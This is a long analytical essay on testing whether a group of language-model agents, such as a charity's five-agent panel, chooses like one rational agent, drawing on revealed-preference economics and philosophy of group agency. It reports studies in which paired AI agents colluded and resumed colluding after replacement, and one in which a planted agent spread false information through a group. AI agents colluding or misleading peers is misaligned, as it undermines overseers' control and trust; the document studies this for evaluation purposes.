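A group's habits can persist after a member is replaced because the remaining members continue them. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), researchers replaced one or both members of pairs of agents that had been colluding. With OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned in 24 of 30 runs when one colluder stayed and in 6 of 15 when both agents were new. With Gemini, it returned in 14 of 15 and 7 of 15 runs, respectively. Only Gemini newcomers became clearly more willing to collude, so in the GPT-6-Luna pairs the remaining colluder was probably the main reason collusion returned. Some collusion also comes from the models rather than the pair's history, since it occurred even when both agents were new.

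A new agent may change the group's choice without bringing a new preference. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) found that how far an agent's opinion shifts depends mostly on the model receiving a message, and less on the model sending it. If a more easily persuaded model replaces one of the charity's agents, it might start with the same favourite project as its predecessor but drop that project after one round.

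Such changes won't show up in performance scores, because two groups of agents can get the same score on a task and still rank a clinic and a well differently. In *Agents that Matter* (2026), replacing the model behind one agent changed the average success rate on a planning task by only a few points, as long as the substitute worked properly.

The charity's tester could therefore run the full set of pairwise questions before and after each of these changes:

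1. No change, as a control.
2. One agent replaced by a fresh copy with the same model and instructions but no memory.
3. One agent moved to a different model, with its instructions and memory kept.
4. All five agents replaced by fresh copies, first with the shared records kept and then with them deleted.

If the group's choices stay the same after the complete replacement only when the shared records remain, the records preserved the preference. If the choices stay the same even without the records, they must come from the models, the instructions or the voting rule. The tester should also repeat the second and third changes for each agent in turn. If three agents favour the clinic and two favour the school, for example, replacing one agent can reverse the vote only if that agent favoured the clinic.

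Newcomers may also need time to have their full effect. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), populations of language-model agents developing shared conventions typically took about 200 rounds to narrow these to three or fewer, and only a minority of runs settled on one. A group that looks unchanged right after a replacement may still be shifting, so it makes sense to retest it later and compare it with an unaltered copy that has done the same work.

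## Comparing the collective with its members and with chance

Suppose the charity's agents choose between the projects in every pair from a set of five, and in 90 percent of runs their choices contain no cycle. That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, because one of the agents might score 90 percent by itself, and on an easier test coin flips would score almost as high.

### What chance would score

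A chooser could flip a coin for each pair of projects, record the results, and give the same answer whenever a pair comes up again. Repeating the questions wouldn't reveal that its choices were random. With three projects, there are three pairs and eight possible sets of answers. Only two of these are cycles, so the chooser would pass a transitivity test 75 percent of the time. With five projects, there are ten pairs and 1,024 possible sets of answers. Only 120 of these fit a ranking, one for each way to rank the projects.

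| Projects | Pairs | Possible sets of answers | Sets that fit a ranking | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |

One large set of projects is a much harder test than several small ones. Three separate sets of three projects take nine questions, almost as many as one set of five, but a random chooser passes all three sets 42 percent of the time.

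Some mindless rules choose far more consistently than a coin. A group that always picked the project whose name comes first in the alphabet would rank the clinic above the school and the school above the well in every run, and would never produce a cycle. To detect this, the tester can swap the names between projects and check whether the ranking follows the projects or the names.

With a group, the tester also has to decide whether to randomize each answer or each member's ranking. If five agents each flip a coin on every question and then vote, the majority's choice is also a coin flip, and the group passes the three-project test 75 percent of the time. But if each agent has a consistent ranking drawn at random, the majority vote avoids a cycle about 93 percent of the time. So a score in the low nineties on three projects may show only that the members are consistent, even if their rankings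 are unrelated.

### Chance in budget tests

Budget tests can be even easier to pass by luck. The standard check comes from *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987). The tester simulates shoppers who pick a random point on each budget line, with every division of the money equally likely. The share of these shoppers who violate GARP is the *power* of the test. If the power is low, a pass is weak evidence that the chooser is rational.

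In the nets-and-books example, where prices of €1 and €2 swap overnight, a random shopper contradicts itself only if it spends less than a third of its money on the cheaper good on both days. The chance of that is 1/3 × 1/3, so the test's power is about 11 percent and the shopper passes 89 percent of the time. Adding days on which the budget lines cross raises the power. If a shopper's income grows every year and relative prices don't change, its budgets never cross, and no purchases could violate GARP. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) cites this as a reason why tests on annual household data can be weak.

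Bronars's random shopper comes from an argument the economist Gary Becker made in 1962. Peck (2004) describes the two kinds of irrational consumer Becker considered, one who keeps doing what they did before whatever the price and one who chooses at random. Becker showed that total demand can fall when a price rises even if consumers aren't rational. Suppose nets and books both cost €1 a crate and a large number of consumers each spend €10 at random. On average they buy 5 crates of each. Then the price of nets doubles, and each consumer receives an extra €5, so that they could still afford what the average consumer bought before. They now spend €7.50 on nets on average, which buys only 3.75 crates. They buy fewer nets without deciding to economize, because the higher price puts many of the combinations with a lot of nets out of reach.

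Averaging many agents' random choices makes a group look rational. As the number of random agents grows, their average purchase approaches an even split of the money, and an even split fits a utility function exactly. If five random agents average their allocations on the two nets-and-books days, the group violates GARP only 1 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for one random agent. A tester whose group averages allocations should therefore simulate groups of random agents and compare the real group's CCEI (the efficiency score from 0 to 1) with theirs.

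Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recounts the economist Israel Kirzner's reply that Becker's argument hadn't really eliminated rationality, because it assumed that consumers take prices as given. Similarly, the tester in a budget test sets the prices and rejects any purchase that exceeds the budget, so some of the order in the recorded choices comes from the tester.

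Few real choosers are as erratic as Bronars's shopper, so being more consistent than it may be too easy a test. Andreoni and colleagues propose building the random choosers from choices that real participants made at each set of prices. With the charity's agents, the tester would record what each one buys alone, then create artificial choosers by picking one agent's purchase at random for every budget. Such a chooser behaves exactly like a group that lets a randomly picked member decide each purchase. If the real group is no more consistent than these artificial choosers, it may only be passing control from agent to agent.

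For records with no violations, Andreoni and colleagues also propose measuring how much the budgets would have to grow before the choices contradicted each other. If a group splits its money evenly on both nets-and-books days, the budgets would have to grow by 25 percent. A large figure indicates a weak test, because only a big mistake would have shown up.

Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, point out that ten consistent purchases can be luck, just as a student can pass a ten-question exam by guessing. They prove that a tester can calculate how many purchases are enough to detect a departure from rationality of a given size, but the tester must know how sharply the chooser's purchases can respond to prices, which is usually unknown. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, reverse the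 burden of proof by assuming that the consumer behaves randomly and accepting approximate rationality only if the data provide strong enough evidence against that assumption. This suits a new AI system because there is little reason to assume in advance that five agents will act like one shopper.

### Separating the vote, the talk and the extra computation

A group that beats chance may still do no better than its members. To find out what the group adds, the tester can run the same questions under several conditions. The charity's usual procedure takes 20 model calls per answer. The scores here are invented.

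| Condition | Calls per answer | Runs without a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| One member alone (average of the five) | 1 | 70% |
| Five members vote without talking | 5 | 78% |
| Five members rethink alone for three rounds, then vote | 20 | 86% |
| Five members talk for three rounds, then vote | 20 | 90% |
| Five members talk for three rounds, then one decides | 16 | 88% |
| One agent uses all 20 calls | 20 | 89% |

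Voting raises the score from 70 to 78 percent, which is the aggregation effect. Three rounds of discussion add another 12 points. When members instead reconsider their answers three times in isolation, the score rises to 86 percent, so 8 of the 12 points come from reconsidering and 4 from reading each other's messages.

Running the agents without interaction as a control can change a conclusion considerably. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many important facts a group of language models loses as it discusses a news story. GPT-4.1 agents lost 67.8 percent of them after three rounds of discussion, and 19.2 percent after three rounds without interacting. More than a quarter of the loss would therefore have happened without any communication.

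In the invented results, one agent with 20 calls does about as well as the full group, so the charity would have no reason to credit teamwork for the group's consistency. The agent can use its calls to answer many times from scratch and take the most common answer, which amounts to a large vote among copies that never talk, or to draft one answer and keep revising it. The two methods may score differently, so the tester should try both. Matching the amount of text processed is also fairer than matching the number of calls, because agents in a discussion have to read an ever longer transcript. Wan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the advantage of discussion shrank once the single agent had a better prompt.

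Comparing the vote with the condition in which one member decides after the discussion shows whether voting still matters once everybody has talked. Comparing that member's choices with the ones it makes alone shows whether it used what it heard. If its choices in the two conditions are the same on every pair, the other four agents made no difference to them.

Detecting small differences takes many runs. With 100 runs per condition, the 4-point gap between rethinking alone and talking is less than one standard error. With 1,000 runs, the gap is nearly three standard errors, but each run covers ten pairs at 20 calls each, so running the full procedure 1,000 times takes 200,000 calls. One ballot from each member before the discussion is enough to score both the members alone and the vote without discussion.

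The tester should compare the rankings as well as the scores. Two conditions can both be free of cycles in 90 percent of runs even though the group ranks the clinic first in one and the well first in the other. In that case the discussion has changed what the group prefers without making it more or less consistent.

### Copies that agree before they meet

Five copies of one model may agree because they had the same training. If the model has a stable ranking of the projects, all five copies will show that ranking whether or not they talk, even if each works for a different charity. The group would then pass the coherence test because the model's own ranking is coherent.

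Flechtner measured how diverse groups of language-model agents are before they start talking. Each agent rated a set of statements about a topic and ranked some policy options, and diversity was the average distance between the agents' answers. Groups of five started with roughly a third of the diversity of human citizens' assemblies. Flechtner warns that evaluators who ignore this will mistake "convergence among the already-similar" for the integration of different views.

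To check whether discussion produces the agreement, the tester can form artificial groups of agents from different runs. If agents from different runs agree on 94 percent of pairs, and agents in the same discussion agree on 95 percent, the discussion explains almost none of the agreement. The tester can also combine each artificial group's choices by vote and score the results for cycles.

Using different models only partly solves the problem. Models from different companies learn from overlapping text, and Flechtner notes that they differ only slightly in perspective. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, groups that combined GPT, Gemini and Qwen models kept more of the important facts than groups of three GPT models, but their final statements still grew more alike. When a mixed group passes a coherence test, that is better evidence that the procedure produces coherence than when a group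 of copies passes, but only if the models disagree when the tester asks each one separately.

### Whether interaction changes preferences

Two studies have found that language models choose differently in groups than alone, and a third found that groups mostly end up where the model started.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, published in August 2026, agents played a naming game. In each interaction, two agents drawn at random from a population each picked one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five interactions, and the instructions didn't mention reaching agreement across the whole population. The researchers tested eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", on four models. To simulate large populations with less computation, they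 measured the probability that a model would choose each word in each of the 1,365 possible memory states, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. Runs with the actual models gave very similar results.

Interaction sometimes strengthened a bias that the agents already had. In other cases, agents with no initial preference settled on one of the words far more often than the other, or a population agreed on the word that its members had initially disfavoured. Populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his", although the four models had nearly the same leanings when their agents chose alone.

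The number of agents also affected the outcome. For the words "White" and "African", single GPT-4o agents were close to neutral, but populations settled on "African" in 60 percent of runs with 3 agents, 72 percent with 10, 98 percent with 100 and every run with 1,000. In small populations, a word that gains an early lead by chance tends to win, but in larger ones chance averages out and the agents' systematic responses to each other decide the result. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, the preference of individual Llama agents reversed only in populations of six or more, so a test with five agents would have missed the reversal.

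The naming game differs greatly from choosing between a clinic and a well. Neither word is better than the other, and the agents earn points only by matching, so a population that reverses its members' initial bias isn't acting against their goals. The researchers confirmed that the effect of group size persists when agents add short explanations of their choices, but they have yet to check whether reversals do. All the agents in a population ran on the same model. These results are a reason to repeat a coherence test at several group sizes rather than assume that nine agents will choose as five did.

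*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* examines moral dilemmas. Six models rated the acceptability of actions such as pushing one person to their death to save five, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each model did this alone, then in groups of two or three copies that talked for six rounds and worked toward a shared judgment. In dilemmas where the agent would harm someone directly, the groups found the harm more acceptable than the single models did. Their odds of giving a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high. In dilemmas where the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch, ratings did not change significantly. Google's Gemma 3 shifted most, and GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three.

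Five of the models are open-weight systems from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models. The design also lacks some of the controls in the charity's table. The groups had six rounds of text and an instruction to seek agreement, and the single models had neither, so the shift could come partly from thinking longer. The explanation of the shift is less certain than the shift itself. The study reports that groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but five of its six per-model estimates point toward less impartiality.

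Wan and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction. They had agents discuss 710 personal conflicts from an online forum, on which human judges had disagreed, and 1,044 questions about news stories. They gave each agent some of the facts and told it to start from "yes" or "no". After three rounds, they compared the group's majority with the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly. The two matched in 59 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the model, the kind of question and who could read whose messages. Wan and colleagues conclude that discussion often brings a group back to what its model already favoured.

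The match rate needs its own baseline. If a model and a group each answer "yes" to 80 percent of questions for unrelated reasons, their answers will still match 68 percent of the time. A match rate clearly above the baseline would be stronger evidence of a pull toward the model's own view.

The three findings conflict less than they seem to. Wan and colleagues counted yes-or-no answers, while the moral study used a seven-point scale, on which a rating can rise from 2 to 3 without turning a "no" into a "yes". A high match rate is also compatible with a systematic shift. If a model alone approves of 400 acts out of 1,000, and a group reverses 180 of the model's refusals and 120 of its approvals, the group matches the model 70 percent of the time but approves of 460 acts.

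The studies also differed in where the agents started. Wan and colleagues assigned the starting positions, so a return to the model's usual view may only mean that the instructions lost their effect. In the other two studies, the agents started from the model's own leanings and moved away from them.

In the naming game, the simulated agents consisted entirely of one model's probabilities, and in large populations those probabilities determined the result. The result depended on how the model responds after a partner agrees or disagrees with it, which nobody can learn by asking the model one question. Discussion might therefore lead a group to a position that is typical of its model but different from the model's first answer.

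A tester could check this by running groups of one model on the same questions twice, once with assigned starting positions and once with the agents' own, and comparing both with the model's direct answers. If both kinds of group reach the same final answers, and these differ from the direct answers, all three studies could be right. If the groups with assigned positions return to the direct answers while the others move away from them, the starting position matters more than the model. Each comparison needs several group sizes and a single agent that reconsiders its answer alone for the same number of rounds.

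### Scores for "collective rationality"

Some benchmarks score groups, but they don't test whether a group chooses like a single rational agent. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a two-part category called collective rationality. In the first part, copies of a model play games in which they do best by cooperating or coordinating. They are scored on efficiency, meaning where their earnings fall between the lowest and highest possible. In the second, groups answer general-knowledge, multiple-choice and mathematics questions by combining answers or debating, and are scored on accuracy. Nearly all the models beat people at the games overall, which the researchers attribute to the models' steadier strategies.

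Neither score shows whether a group has a consistent ranking. In battle of the sexes, one of the games, two players want to coordinate on the same option, but each prefers a different one. The best they can do over many rounds is to take turns, which most of the models failed to do. A pair that did take turns would earn a high efficiency score, but in a repeated-choice test of the kind used for preference cycles, it would pick each option half the time and appear to have no preference. A pair that always chose the option one player likes would be perfectly consistent but would never share the gains fairly.

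### Disturbing the group and testing it again

Comparing conditions shows where a group's consistency comes from on average. The tester can learn more by making it hard for the group to be consistent.

The clearest way to do this is to give the agents goals that will produce a cycle if they simply vote. For the charity's five agents, the instructions could be as follows.

| Agents | Ranks first | Ranks second | Ranks third |
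|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Clinic | Well | School |
| 3 and 4 | Well | School | Clinic |
| 5 | School | Clinic | Well |

Without discussion, the clinic beats the well by three votes to two, the well beats the school by four to one, and the school beats the clinic by three to two. The tester should first ask each agent alone, to check that it follows its instructions. Then the agents discuss each pair and vote. If the group's choices still cycle, discussion did not reconcile the agents' goals. If they form a ranking, discussion must have changed some votes, and the tester should find out how.

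The agents may have found a compromise, or they may have dropped their instructions and gone back to the ranking their shared model favours. To tell these apart, the tester can rotate the projects through the table. In the version shown, the well has the broadest support, since only one agent ranks it last. The school takes the well's place in the next version, and the clinic does in the third. If the group's favourite changes with the assignment, the group is combining its members' goals. If the group favours the clinic every time, it is probably following the model's own ranking. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions much more diverse than usual, so the tester could also vary how firmly the agents are told to hold to their goals.

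Cutting communication is simpler. The tester stops the agents from reading each other's messages, changes nothing else, and repeats the test. If the ranking stays the same, it didn't depend on interaction. The tester can also cut only some of the links, for example by arranging the agents in a chain in which each reads only its neighbours. Biologists isolated ants completely from their colonies and found that decoys then swayed them. For AI agents, the loss of consistency may be much smaller, at least with copies of a model that gives the same answer every time.

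The third intervention replaces one agent with another whose goals or information differ. The tester can first use the solo choices of the newcomer and the four remaining agents to predict how the group would vote without discussion. Any change beyond that prediction comes from the newcomer's influence on the others. Wan and colleagues tested an extreme version on news stories by giving one GPT-4.1 agent false information and an opposing position. The false information reached the group's final output in 58.9 percent of cases, and 37.4 percent of the other agents repeated it in their own conclusions. GPT-4.1 had identified all of these falsehoods when it could read the complete story. But in the discussion each agent held only part of the true story, so the result may reflect missing information as much as persuasion. A tester can separate the two by giving every agent all the documents and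 running the swap again.

After each intervention, the tester should restore the original group and repeat the first test. If the group doesn't return to its original ranking, something else has changed, such as the provider's version of the model, so the tester can't attribute the earlier differences to the interventions.

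## What a pass or a failure shows about single agency

Suppose the charity's group passes everything. Its choices contain no cycles, they survive rewording, decoys and a change of first speaker, no trader can profit from them, and the January plan still stands in June. The group also does better on these tests than its members do alone. The staff may conclude that they are dealing with one agent that happens to run on five language models. Written out, their argument is:

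1. The group's choices are consistent.
2. So some utility function fits them.
3. So the group behaves like one agent trying to maximize that function.
4. Whatever behaves like one agent is one agent.

The tests are evidence for the first claim, and the second follows mathematically if the list of options is finite. The steps to the third and fourth claims are much weaker. A fitted utility function can be empty, or it can predict only more answers of the same kind, and philosophers disagree about whether behaviour is enough for agency.

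### Almost any behaviour fits some utility function

A group that chooses the clinic over the well, the well over the school, and the school over the clinic can still be described as maximizing utility if each outcome includes the alternative that was on offer. "The clinic, when the well was the alternative" and "the clinic, when the school was the alternative" are then different outcomes, so there are six outcomes instead of three. If the three that the group chose have a utility of 1 and the three it turned down have a utility of 0, the group maximizes utility on every question. The same redescription works for a group that pays three euros to end up where it started, since "the school grant after a round trip" might be worth more to it than "the school grant, never traded".

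The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives an extreme example in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). If outcomes are complete histories of the world, a utility function can assign 1 to every history in which a system does exactly what it would do anyway, and 0 to the rest. A robot that only twitches then maximizes expected utility. Shah was answering an argument, common in AI safety, that capable AI systems will come to maximize expected utility because they would otherwise be open to exploitation, and will therefore pursue goals. His example shows that maximizing some utility function doesn't imply having a goal in any ordinary sense.

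The usual reply is to restrict the descriptions. The philosopher John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that two outcomes should count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. On that rule, funding the clinic is the same outcome whichever project was the alternative, so the preferences are cyclic again. The rule can also justify finer descriptions. If the charity has promised a town its clinic, funding the school breaks that promise only if the clinic was available, so it is reasonable to treat funding the school with and without that option as two outcomes.

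A tester can apply this by listing, before the first trial, the differences that count, such as which project gets the money and how much is left over. A pass then means that the group's choices fit a utility function over outcomes described by those differences. With five projects, a random chooser would pass only about 12 percent of the time. The result depends, however, on the tester's idea of what the group could reasonably care about. A group that deliberately alternates its grants between two villages will seem to have no preference, although a description that included last year's grant would reveal a simple rule. When a group fails, the tester can look for a missing feature of this kind, but should try the new description on fresh questions, because one can always find a description that fits the old answers.

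The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked a different step of the same AI safety argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He argued that none of the theorems people cite for it shows that a chooser must maximize expected utility or else risk a sure loss. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that a chooser can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer exactly when its preferences meet conditions such as completeness and transitivity. It doesn't show that violating those conditions leads to losses. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that, but Thornley thinks they fail for completeness, because a chooser with gaps in its preferences can protect itself by never taking an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

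The charity's committee with vetoes has such gaps, and no trader could exploit it as long as both agents were present. Wentworth and Lorell reply that its members have reason to bargain the gaps away, but their argument is about gains the committee would miss and doesn't establish that a trader could force a sure loss on it. So a group can pass every exploitation test without having a utility function, and passing is weak evidence that a single goal guides its choices.

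### A ranking may predict choices and little else

If the group ranks the clinic highest, one might expect it to do something for the clinic besides choosing it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven individual language models. They asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes in four areas. Three areas covered numbers of lives saved, among people of different religions, people of different countries, or animals of different species. The fourth covered political policies. The researchers fitted a utility function to some of the choices and used it to predict the others. The predictions were right 94.4 percent of the time on average, and at least 88.9 percent for every combination of model and area.

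The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the piece won a competition. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged each pair of pieces without seeing what the sponsor had promised. In 8,400 comparisons, leaving out ties, the pieces written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain.

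The models could have written better. When the researchers added a plea for effort to the prompt, judges preferred the resulting pieces in 76.8 percent of comparisons, and the gain was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Telling a model it was "world-class" at the task rather than "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2 percent.

The promised outcome did matter in one case, where pieces written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with pieces written for no cause. But Zhou and Ackerman picked the harmful causes because developers had probably trained the models to reject them, so the low win rate may reflect a trained aversion rather than the models' own rankings.

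Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in choice experiments are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model elsewhere. They report that promising a preferred outcome did no better than promising nothing. This makes it less likely that the models worked hard for every outcome because even most of the low-ranked ones saved lives. The more important limit is that the study measured only the quality of writing. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Some behaviour may therefore follow a model's ranking even though effort doesn't.

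The experiment would be easy to repeat on the charity's group. The tester would ask the five agents to write a report together, promise the clinic in half the runs and the school in the other half, and have judges compare the reports blind. If the reports are equally good, the staff can still use the group's ranking to predict its next choice, but not how hard it will work or what it will do when nobody asks it to choose.

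### Whether a one-agent model survives a change

Jørgensen and colleagues propose a more demanding standard, under which a group is a collective agent if a model that treats it as one rational decision-maker with one goal predicts what it does, even after deliberate changes to the members or their situation (*interventions*).

The account compares two causal models. The detailed one contains every member, what each wants and how each responds to the others. The simple one contains a single decision-maker with a utility function. A translation matches changes among the members to changes in the simple model, for example a shift in one member's goal to a shift in the group's goal. The simple model is valid if, for every change the translation covers, both models give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. An ordinary coherence test checks something close to the special case with no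 changes.

Jørgensen and colleagues' smallest example is *actor-critic*, a common design in machine learning. The actor picks the action that the critic rates highest, and the critic tries only to rate actions accurately. Neither aims at the reward the designers want. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a one-step version of the pair is equivalent to a single agent that maximizes the reward, and that this remains true when someone changes how actions affect the world or which states bring a reward.

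Suppose a charity uses one agent that estimates how many people each project would help and cares only about being accurate, and another that always picks the project with the highest estimate. If they have picked a clinic and its rent triples, the clinic's estimate falls and the second agent picks a different project. Together they act as one agent that wants to help as many people as possible, although neither has that goal.

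Because a constant utility function fits any behaviour, the account also defines a *non-trivial* agent as one whose policy differs between at least two situations. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if each member's policy stays the same whatever changes around it. The proof assumes that the simple model doesn't merge situations that the members' decisions depend on. Five agents that return the same ballots whatever the projects cost or achieve could therefore pass every cycle test without being a non-trivial agent as a group.

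Language models make this hard to apply. A deployed model's weights are usually fixed, so the probability of each response to a given text is fixed too. Suppose the tester tells the group about the clinic's rent and the group switches to the well. A modeller could describe this as a policy that changed with the facts, or as an unchanging policy that received a different input. The first description would be closer to what the charity means by pursuing a goal, but the tester has to choose between them before running the test.

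The researchers also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, where the citizens of each country vote on how much it pollutes. A citizen's utility is

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²,

where q is their own country's pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. So citizens gain from their own country's pollution, at a diminishing rate, and suffer from everyone's. The interventions reduced a by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. The simple model treated each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 interventions how to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, and the researchers tested it on 500 others.

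| How each country decides | Error of the one-agent model | Error if one assumes nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences and the country maximizes their total utility, with payments that reward honesty | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A citizen drawn at random decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Errors are average differences between predicted and actual pollution, summed over the five countries. The one-agent model predicts pollution well under the first two rules but fails when a random citizen decides. This matches the case of the charity's random spokesperson, whose choices pass the mixture test for transitive preferences even though they don't come from a single ranking.

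The network's success is limited evidence of single agency because utility functions are easy to fit. The network can give every country a new utility function after every intervention, and for any set of pollution levels, some set of utility functions produces exactly those levels. The low errors show that pollution under these two rules depends on citizens' preferences in a regular way. With a random dictator, the same preferences can lead to different results, so no fixed translation of preferences into utility functions can be accurate. A harder test would let each country's utility function depend only on its own citizens. Its reactions to changes abroad would then have to follow from a goal that those changes don't affect.

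Even so, interventions can separate explanations that choice data can't. Suppose the charity's group ranks clinic, well, school, which is also their order by how many people each would help. Its choices fit both a goal of helping as many people as possible and a simple preference for clinics. If the tester tells the group that the clinic's rent has tripled, so that the well would now help more people, it should switch to the well only if its goal is to help the most people. The tester can also instruct one agent to care more about education, write down how that should change the group's goal, and check whether the group's other choices change accordingly.

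### What philosophers require of a group agent

Passing such tests would show that the group behaves like one agent. For some philosophers, little or nothing more is needed.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) builds on his work with Pettit and defines an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are, has states encoding how it would like them to be, and can act on its environment on the basis of both. A firm, a court or a robot can meet these conditions. He argues that some groups really do meet them, because social scientists can't make sense of the behaviour of firms and states without attributing goals to them. If we have to attribute a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has the property. Pedestrians on the same street don't qualify as a group agent, and neither do workers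 on strike, who act together while each remains the one who acts. A group whose members disagree deeply can still qualify if we need to treat it as an agent to explain what it does.

On this view, a coherence test gives evidence about the group's goals but much less about its beliefs, because the tester normally keeps the facts the same. List's argument also depends on the information the observer has. When the charity's agents vote and the tester has all five ballots, the tester can explain that one decision from the ballots and the counting rule, without attributing anything to the group. Attributing a goal to the group is justified if the goal explains a pattern across many decisions more simply than five sets of ballots would.

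Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, distinguishes a group agent from people who merely act together. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child share an aim and carry out a plan, but nothing about how they are organized settles what the group would have done if there had been a life raft, or if they had been hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company or a church has goals that outlast one situation and procedures for working out how to pursue them in the next, which Pettit calls *purposive flexibility*. A sunflower that follows the sun lacks it because it copes with too little variation. A group agent must also be disposed to update its attitudes as circumstances change, and to keep doing so when its personnel change.

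By this standard, a hundred questions about the same three projects count as a single case, even if the answers are all consistent. Tests that change the facts or replace the members bear most directly on Pettit's condition.

Pettit adds requirements for groups of people. The members must intentionally go along with their roles, even if unwillingly or for lack of an acceptable alternative. They must also let an authorized spokesperson, or a voice they construct together, guide the group, which can then make and honour commitments. Ant colonies and beehives count as group agents without such acquiescence, because the insects' contributions are more or less mechanical. Pettit discusses people and animals, so it is an open question which pattern AI members would follow.

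In the test of plans over time, a group that keeps its January plan only because it can see a record of the plan still shows commitment, one of the capacities that Pettit expects of a group agent.

*Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend, 2013) raises a puzzle about how a group agent forms. On Pettit's account, individuals become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group, but it is hard to see how they could do this together unless they were already an agent. This is easy to explain for the charity's system because a developer set up the discussion and the vote. The puzzle would arise again if the five agents discovered a cycle in their votes and had to adopt a new rule themselves.

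*Interpretivists* hold that to have beliefs and desires is to be interpretable as having them. As List recounts, Daniel Dennett counts anything as an intentional system if its behaviour is "usefully and voluminously predictable" by interpreting it in this way. A volcano isn't one, because we can explain it better with physics. Deborah Tollefsen has defended an interpretivist view of organizations and argued that corporations really have intentional states.

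An interpretivist could treat a coherence test as direct evidence, provided that the ranking predicts choices the tester hasn't yet seen. The strength of that evidence depends on how wide a range of behavior the ranking predicts. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices very well but did not predict effort at all, so the predictions were useful but limited in range.

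*Explaining Collective Agency* objects to treating the group as a black box. It defends an "internalist" interpretivism, in which the main evidence for a group's attitudes should be the attitudes of the members who take part in its internal processes. Two groups might both pick the clinic every time, one because all five agents judge that it helps the most people, and the other because the agent that speaks first always suggests it. An internalist would attribute different attitudes to these groups. The tester can keep the agents' messages and private ballots as evidence of the members' attitudes, though an agent's written reasons may not be what led to its choice.

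*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a more radical objection from the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez. He holds that a corporation's actions always originate in its members and that only beings with conscious minds literally have intentions, so we can speak of a corporation only *as if* it had them. On this view, no choice data could show that the group literally has intentions. The consciousness requirement would also rule out the five members unless they are conscious, so it gives no reason to treat them as the real agents instead.

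### Rovane's dispute with List and Pettit

Rovane agrees that group agents exist but thinks List and Pettit have misjudged what follows from this. For her, rational unity always takes effort and will, even in a human being. She calls the set of thoughts from which an agent deliberates a *rational point of view*. It can coincide with one human life, include thoughts from several people, or include only some of one person's thoughts.

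A hospital manager might deliberate at work only from the hospital's considerations, setting aside her own and her family's. On Rovane's view, the thoughts she contributes there belong to the hospital's point of view, which is literally larger than one person. She runs the rest of her life from the smaller point of view that remains. She may achieve unity within each part of her life, but she usually can't also achieve it across the whole. Rovane therefore finds List and Pettit's view unstable, since it holds that the group is a real agent while its members remain natural persons just as before. She thinks the political agency that Rousseau and Rawls describe is different because it leaves each human being intact as a separate agent.

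List and Pettit can reply that members of a group agent take part intentionally, and that we hold each of them responsible for doing so. The manager who sets her family aside at work is still the person who decided to do so, and she can object or resign. On this view, even a fully unified group would have members who remained agents. Rovane could answer that when the manager steps back to consider resigning, she has left the hospital's point of view and resumed her own. They disagree about what makes something one agent. Pettit stresses who can choose to take part and answer for it, while Rovane stresses which considerations belong to one deliberation.

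An AI agent created only to sit on the charity's panel has no life outside the panel's work, so that work can't split its life, and much of what troubles Rovane about human members doesn't arise. Her view also allows one language model to contain several points of view, which would fit the models whose answers Chawla and colleagues could best explain with several rankings.

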